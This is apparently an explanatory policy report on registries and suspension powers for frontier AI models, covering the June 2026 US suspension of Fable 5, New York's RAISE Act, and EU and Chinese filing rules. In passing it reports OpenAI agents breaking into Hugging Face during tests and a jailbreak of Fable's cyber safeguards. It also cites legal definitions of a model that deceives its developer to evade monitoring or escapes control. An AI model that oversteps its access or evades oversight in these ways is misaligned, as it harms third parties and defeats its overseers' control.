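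If the law required a check, most hospitals would probably comply, since they have lawyers and auditors. But copies on private computers would keep running. Anyone can also alter a copy and release it under a new name, and a buyer may not recognise it as the suspended model. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of OpenAI's open model from which members of the public removed most of the safeguards. Buyers who refuse a model also put less pressure on a developer that gives its weights away, because it has fewer sales to lose. A registry therefore has the most influence over an open model before its release.

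When a developer uses a model only inside its own company, there is no buyer to refuse it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own tests. A law could forbid internal use of a suspended model, but officials would need inspectors or whistleblowers to discover violations.

Small buyers may be unable to tell whether they must check a model's registration. McKernon and colleagues would require a check only for models that meet the conditions for registration. If a clinic finds no entry for a model, the model could be small and exempt or large and illegal, and the training compute that determines which is often secret. The clinic could ask the reseller, who chose the model and is better placed to find out, for a written guarantee that the model is either registered or exempt.

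Criminals will not register, and some sellers will deal with them anyway. Hadfield and colleagues conceded in 2023 that nearly everyone who registers will mean no harm, but argued that a refusal to register would show the police whom to examine. That could work against a company openly selling an unregistered model, but it would help little against a gang running a downloaded copy in private, because the police may never learn that the copy exists. Arbel and colleagues expect unregistered agents to have trouble buying computing power, which would hinder the gang only if it needed to rent machines from a law-abiding firm.

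### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market without using a registry or placing any duty on buyers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 only days earlier as a public version of the more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards that blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

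The order was a letter from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" notice, by which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has often sent such notices about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department cited two provisions:

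- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter did not explain which such uses the models made possible, or why the ban covered all foreigners.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is doubtful that giving someone access to a model is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But Fable's users received only its answers, not its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has said that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might distil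 the model from enough of its answers. The essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That is also possible, though difficult, and the deemed export rule still exempts the version that runs. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

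The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports the company's complaint that officials had described the technique only verbally. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases.

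On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court. Three days later the government let selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal. Critics said the shutdown had given Chinese open-source developers time to catch up.

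A registry would not have made this shutdown much faster. Anthropic is a US company that controlled access to its models and obeyed, so one letter was enough. By Anthropic's account, US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so they already knew something about the model. But no statute defined how dangerous a model must be before the government may stop it, and officials had no set procedure for deciding whether Fable met that standard. A registry that buyers must check would be more useful if a foreign developer or a local reseller kept selling after such an order.

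### Whether a revocable registration is a licence

When the restrictions ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). In the same month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. Approval before sale is licensing, and a common worry is that a register with an off-switch would lead to it.

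McKernon and colleagues say that a registry should contain no licensing requirements and is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet they list licensing and compulsory on-off switches among the later policies that a registry could make possible. They describe licensing as including a way to remove a product from the market, as a suspension does. Hadfield and colleagues also called registration a foundation for licensing, for instance of models that help run the power grid.

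Whether registration with a power to suspend amounts to licensing depends on the grounds for suspension. If officials may suspend an entry only because the developer failed to file or filed falsely, the developer can restore it by filing properly, and nobody has to judge the model. Hadfield would also let officials suspend a model because of the risk it poses, for example after one developer reports a dangerous capability that others have not yet tested for. To do this consistently, officials need a standard of acceptable risk, and requiring models to meet that standard to stay on sale is close to licensing them.

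Licensing still differs from registration in practice, because it keeps a model off the market until officials act. A year's backlog at the licensing office would therefore delay every release. Under registration, the model stays on sale in the meantime, and officials have to justify stopping it.

Suspending dangerous models could also discourage testing. The registry proposals require no tests, so a developer who knows that a bad result could take its model off the market has a reason not to test it. Penalties for false filings would not prevent this, because a developer that skips a test has no result to leave out. Lawmakers could require some tests, which would move the system closer to licensing, or they could promise developers time to fix any danger they report promptly.

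### Notice, evidence and appeal

A missing or false filing is rarely urgent. Officials can tell the developer what is wrong and allow a few weeks for a correction before suspending anything. If a model endangers lives, they may have to act without warning, but they can still give written reasons the same day and defend them before a judge soon after. In June, Anthropic received a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern.

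Rozenshtein called on Congress to set standards and a process for such orders. Anthropic has since drafted a bill, which it confirmed on 16 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a test that is hard to meet. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House. The June order would have failed the draft's test if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, but might have passed if Sacks did, and a judge would have had to decide whose account was right.

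Waiting for a judge could be dangerous if attackers were already using the model. An emergency suspension that lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge extended it would avoid that delay. The judge would also need to know whether rival models can do the same thing, since attackers could switch to one of them. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Because of this, and because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, some observers suspected that officials had singled the company out. Requiring officials to give reasons and treat similar models alike would make that suspicion easier to test.

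## Registration and reporting laws in the United States

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 created the country's first reporting duty for frontier models. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to report on the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry.

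In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, the cost of which trade associations disputed. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Congress has not replaced the order's reporting requirement, but several states have since passed laws that use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's law also creates a register, but developers will have to disclose much less about each model than Biden's order required.

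### How New York rewrote its law

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

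The amendments removed some of the RAISE Act's stricter parts and brought it close to SB 53, a law California adopted in 2025. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an earlier version that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. That version also covered any model that a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling from a frontier model. The final Act has neither provision, so a company that only trains a small model on the outputs of another company's large model is outside the law, however capable the small model is.

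### Who has to register

The amended text on the New York State Senate's website defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The Act sets no lower threshold for high-risk fields, so it would not cover a specialised biology model even if the model could help someone design a pathogen.

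The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification. New York therefore follows McKernon and colleagues on later training, rather than Ball and Ramakrishnan. The Act has no rule for failed training runs or training text generated by another model, but the state could settle both by regulation.

A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute. A hospital that fine-tunes a large open-weight model for its own use is therefore probably not a frontier developer, because someone else used most of the compute. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an AI product does not bring a business under the developer rules.

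Only a "large frontier developer" has to register, which means a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding registration by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

A revenue test produces a different list from Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars and is training a model above the threshold, but has sold nothing, would meet the spending test. New York would not require it to register until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. In the meantime, it would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report if it released a model. If it didn't release its models, the state might not know they existed.

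The Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it can cover a company headquartered in San Francisco. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt for academic research, as is Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computers for researchers.

### The disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the fields:

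- **Identity:** the developer's identity and every name under which it does business.
- **Addresses:** its principal place of business and each office it has in New York.
- **Owners:** for a private company, everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and everyone who held such a stake in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, anyone who beneficially owns 50% or more.
- **Contacts:** a first, second and third contact, with their details, to deal with questions from the state.

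A beneficial owner is the person who controls or profits from a stake, even if the shares are in another name. Private companies must disclose much more in the ownership field than public ones, few of which have a majority owner. Federal securities law already requires most investors with more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their holdings, so this difference matters less than it seems to.

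A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially. A private AI company that keeps raising money might have to file again each time an investor's stake crosses 5%. The state can also ask for more information, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September 2026 that DIGIT had just hired its first full-time employee. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the department has told large developers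 to register by 1 January.

The department divides the cost of running the scheme among developers in "pro rata" shares, called assessments. The Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or anything else. If, for illustration, the scheme cost $10 million a year and ten companies shared the cost equally, each would owe $1 million. The assessment could easily cost a company more than the paperwork.

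New York's register therefore lists developers, not individual models or AI agents. Of the ten kinds of information in the 2024 registry design, New York's disclosure statement covers only the first, the developer's identity and contact details. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts' details, so a hospital could check whether its supplier is on it. The list would not show whether a particular model is above the threshold or which models the supplier still offers.

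The Act also does not require the hospital to check, and it does not let DIGIT suspend a company's entry because one of its models turns out to be dangerous. Hochul may try to change part of this. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that her government is considering "kill switches", which would isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control.

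### What developers must say about their models

Most information about the models will appear on the developers' own websites. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes in detail how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reason for the change.

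The Act requires the developer to follow its own framework and penalises it if it doesn't. This gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. It also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, because a specific commitment is easier to break than a vague one. The requirement to describe the measures "in detail" limits how vague a framework can be, but the Act does not set a level of risk that a model must stay below. A developer may lawfully replace its framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version with a justification.

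Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may put all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model.

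None of these documents has to state the model's training compute, number of parameters or sources of training data. Officials would therefore need to obtain the compute figure some other way to check a developer's claim that it is below the threshold. National Law Review advises companies to record how they calculated training compute in an internal memorandum, but the Act does not require them to send it to anyone.

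The Act covers models that a company uses only internally, which the 2024 registry design left out until release. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. National Law Review reports that, under the department's current guidance, the summary is due within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter. A developer can follow a different schedule if DIGIT agrees to it.

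The quality of these summaries will depend on the assessments behind them. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. But the Act does not specify which tests to run or how often, so a summary might cover only one brief assessment from the quarter.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count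 as property damage. The definition does not cover a model that discriminates against job applicants or gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice.

### The 72-hour and 24-hour clocks

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the Act defines as any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
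- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four therefore require harm to have already occurred. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been harmed, the first item would not require the developer to tell New York, even though officials could help most at that stage. Only the last item clearly works as an early warning, and the developer has to judge for itself whether the deception shows a materially higher risk.

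The developer must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it did. The reasonable-belief condition prevents a company from postponing the deadline by keeping its investigation open. The deadline does not depend on when the incident happened, so a developer that discovers an incident six months later still has 72 hours from the discovery to report it.

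If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Infobae reports that the developer must still file the 72-hour report. Suppose a developer's engineers have good reason to believe at 9 a.m. on Monday that a critical safety incident has occurred, and at 3 p.m. on Tuesday they discover that it could kill someone soon. The company must warn the authorities by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and file with DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

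The report is short and gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later, which makes the short deadline easier to meet. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents. DIGIT must review developers' reports and may review the public's. State law exempts developers' reports from ordinary public-records requests.

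### What disobedience would cost

A large developer that does not file a disclosure statement, or does not correct false information in one, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Over a full year that comes to

365 × $1,000 = $365,000.

The smallest company that has to register has revenue of just over $500 million, so the penalty would be

$365,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.073%

of its revenue. For a person earning $50,000 a year, the same share would be $36.50. The company would also still owe its unpaid assessments.

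The state attorney general, Letitia James, can separately go to court for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The daily penalty comes on top of any others under the Act, so the combined bill could be much larger:

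| Conduct of a large frontier developer | Maximum | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files no disclosure statement for a year (daily penalty only) | $365,000 | 0.073% | 0.002% |
| The same, plus a first violation | $1,365,000 | 0.273% | 0.007% |
| The same, plus a first and a second violation | $4,365,000 | 0.873% | 0.022% |
| Misses four quarterly summaries, each counted as a violation | $10,000,000 | 2% | 0.05% |

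A company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice most of these sums. Hadfield's co-authors in 2024 wanted fines proportional to turnover for this reason, but New York chose fixed amounts. New York also places no duty on buyers that would make an unregistered developer lose its customers. A developer would more likely register to avoid a public lawsuit, or because large customers and investors dislike dealing with a company that openly breaks the law.

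The penalties also have gaps. The attorney general's powers under the Act refer only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. The clause on daily penalties is also badly drafted. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act defines large developers and not large models, so a company could contest a penalty on that ground.

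The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to say how. Attorney General James might also try to use Executive Law § 63(12), a general New York statute that lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A court order barring a developer from operating frontier models in the state would worry it far more than a penalty of $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 she announced a unit to enforce AI law, so the state intends to have lawyers for such cases. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

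### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds something like the independent audit that New York dropped.

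| Law | In force | Reports of critical safety incidents | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Registration of large developers |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Required | Independent audits of compliance |

The disclosure statements in New York's register give officials a telephone number but no way to check whether the answers they get are true. Whistleblowers and auditors could provide that check. An auditor can compare a developer's framework with its records, and an employee may know about a test result that the company left out. In practice the same few companies will be subject to all three laws, so an auditor working for Illinois may find problems that officials in New York would want to know about.

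The differences between the state laws are still fairly small. A developer that prepares an incident report within 72 hours for New York can send much the same report to California well before its deadline. Davis Polk notes that New York may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. The federal requirements would have to be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and the developer would have to send New York a copy of whatever it submitted to the federal government.

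### Federal bills and the attempt to override the states

The Trump administration prefers one national standard to a set of state laws. Supporters argue that a model is the same product in every state, and that each of the fifty legislatures could define training compute differently. This argument is weaker for now because New York copied California's definitions, but it would become stronger if other states counted compute differently or required separate audits.

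Congress has already considered overriding the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws standing in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Mondaq). Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

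An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To stop New York from enforcing its law, the federal government would have to persuade a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. The usual ground for a court challenge is pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. But a conflict is hard to show when Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and a president's preference for light regulation is not a federal law.

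A challenger could instead argue that the Act places too great a burden on trade between states, because most of the companies it covers are based elsewhere. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all of the farmers affected were in other states.

Free speech may be a better argument against parts of the Act. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a compulsory public framework likewise forces it to state opinions about the dangers of its own products. New York could answer that safety information about a product is different from opinions about politics. The disclosure statement is the part of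 the law least vulnerable to this challenge, because it resembles the names and addresses that companies routinely file with governments. A court could therefore strike down the framework requirement and keep the register.

Congress could settle the dispute with a statute that either sets a minimum that states may exceed, as many federal environmental laws do, or sets a single standard that states may not add to. Under a single standard, New York's register would survive only if Congress made an exception for it. A federal register could replace New York's and might be better, since a national agency could require filings from every frontier developer in the country, whether or not the developer had a connection with New York.

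The FRONTIER Act in the House and Anthropic's draft bill were two proposals for federal rules under discussion in autumn 2026. Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures that New York and California use to define catastrophic risk. In the state laws, these figures determine what a developer must assess and disclose, whereas in Anthropic's draft they would determine when the government may take a model off the market. A developer's reports to DIGIT could therefore become evidence in a federal case if New York chose to pass them on.

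The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections makes closer scrutiny of AI likely, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). It does not make a federal law likely, because Trump could veto one he thought too strict, and a bill overriding the states would need votes from legislators who may prefer to keep the state laws. The current Congress also has little time left. Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026), discussing a cryptocurrency bill, explains that legislators must generally reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law by then, it would have to start again just as New York's registration deadline passes.

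## Registers in the European Union and China

A developer that registers in New York will often have to file with the EU as well. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies from outside the EU. Developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Separately, companies that sell AI systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, must enter those systems in an EU database. China has required filings for algorithms since 2022 and for generative AI since 2023, and its lists already hold hundreds of entries.

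### Notifying the Commission of a large model

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of New York's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, at an estimated 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between the two. The duties for these models began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they had already released, such as Llama 3.1.

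The official text in the European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The deadline can fall before the model passes the threshold because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, developers plan large training runs carefully and set aside the computing power beforehand. Suppose a developer commits on 1 March to an 80-day run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, starting that day. The model will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold after 20 days, but the developer already knows this on 1 March and must notify the Commission by 15 March. McKernon and colleagues would have let this developer wait until just before release.

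In the notification, the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It can attach evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. For instance, it might argue that the model was trained inefficiently and performs far worse than newer ones. The developer has the burden of proof, so if the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

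The Commission can also designate a model that its developer has not notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. This lets the EU reach distilled models and small reasoning models, which a compute threshold alone would miss. After six months, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only for new reasons.

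The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for the first list and does not specify what it must include about each model. Even a list of model names would help a buyer more than New York's list of developers, because one developer may sell models both above and below the threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission but does not need its permission to release the model. Because of the model's status, the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able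 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in New York.

### The database of high-risk systems

The database covers uses rather than models. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include biometric identification, education, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. AI inside products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under another part of the Act, but the database does not cover it. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. Article 49 sets out who must file, and Annex VIII sets out what each entry must contain.

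| Who files | Main contents of the entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, purpose, data used and operating logic, countries of sale, any certificate, instructions for use | The public |
| Provider that judges its own Annex III system not to be high-risk | Contact details, trade name, purpose, exemption claimed, whether the system is still in use | The public |
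| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection | The public |
| Provider or public user of a system for policing, migration, asylum or border control | A shorter version of the entries above | The Commission and certain national authorities |
| Provider of a system for critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Set by each member state | Set by each member state |

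Most of the fields will be public and machine-readable, according to the legal publisher Lexis+, so a journalist could download the entries and count, for example, how many hiring systems are on sale in Spain.

Private deployers do not register, so if a private bank refuses a customer a loan, the customer can see which credit-scoring systems are on the market but not which one the bank uses. If a city uses a high-risk system to decide on housing benefit and turns a tenant down, the tenant can find the city's entry, read a summary of the expected effects on people's rights and follow the link to the provider.

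The restricted section for policing and migration keeps information from officials as well as from the public. A provider's entry there omits what data the system uses and how it works, and a police force's entry omits both summaries of its impact assessments. The usual argument for secrecy, that criminals could use published details to evade the police, does not explain why the Commission and national supervisors should receive a shorter form. They have to request the missing details case by case, which they can do only once they know what to ask about.

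### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), and it entered into force three days later.

One dispute was over whether providers must register systems that they themselves judge not to be high-risk. A system for a use listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A company might decide that its recruitment software merely sorts CVs into folders, when in practice recruiters never open one of the folders, which in effect rejects the applicants in it. The Commission proposed exempting providers that make this judgement from registration. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green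 light* (2026) reports that the proposal did not survive the legislative process, so these providers must still register.

Legislators shortened the entry. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but deletes two fields that appeared in the original version, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*. One was a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming an exemption, and the other was a list of the countries where the system is available. The public will see which exemption a provider claims but not why the provider believes it applies, and an official in Portugal will not be able to tell from the entry whether a system is on sale there. Providers must still write down their full reasoning before they sell the system, and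 national authorities can demand to see it.

The restricted entry for policing and migration systems does not include the exemption claimed. The legislators also left a small mistake in Article 49, which still requires these entries to include the deleted list of countries.

The Omnibus mainly delays the Act's rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter but not Section 5, which contains the registration duty, so in theory providers have had to register since August 2026. But Section 1 contains both the article that makes a system high-risk and the exemption from it. Until that section applies, no system is legally high-risk, so the duty to register probably has no practical effect before December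 2027.

Systems already on the market may stay out of the database for much longer. The high-risk rules apply to them only if the provider significantly changes their design after the new date. According to the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit can go on selling identical ones. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2031 without an entry. Most software changes often, which limits this gap, but providers will have a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

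### Serious incidents in the EU

The Act defines a serious incident involving an AI system as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. This is much broader than New York's definition. For example, a provider whose hiring system illegally rejects women must report it in the EU but not in New York.

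Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. They normally report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under the Omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. Like registration, and for the same reason, these duties will have little effect before December 2027.

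The Act already requires developers of systemic-risk models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets specific deadlines. Developers that sign the code agree to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody has yet come to harm. New York's law requires a report of such a theft only after death or injury. The EU's rules therefore give earlier warning, but developers that have not signed the code are bound only by the Act's looser deadline.

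### China's algorithm filings

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), requires filings from services with "public opinion attributes" or the capability for "social mobilisation". These are services through which people can express opinions or organise, and in practice they include most public chatbots. The requirement depends on a service's possible influence on society, not on the size of its model. A company that uses generative AI only internally does not have to file.

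The CAC's filing duty began with recommendation algorithms in March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists five types: algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions, such as which courier gets an order. In January 2023 the CAC extended the duty to "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual characters. Both the company offering such a service and the company supplying the technology must file.

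A company has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. If the documents are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The company must display the number prominently and link to the public entry. Officials can read the self-assessment, while users see a short description. The CAC can cancel a filing obtained with false documents and fine the company up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

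This filing mainly requires disclosure, like the registration Hadfield proposes. It is looser on timing, because a company can file after launch, whereas Hadfield would require registration before deployment. But the Chinese rules also require a security assessment, which has become much more demanding for generative AI.

### When filing works as prior approval

Since August 2023, China has had separate rules for generative AI services, with two routes onto the official list. A company that offers its own model to the public completes a "filing" with its local cyberspace office and then the CAC. A company whose application only calls a model already on the list completes a simpler "registration" with the local office. For example, a travel agency that adds a chat assistant running on a listed model would take the second route.

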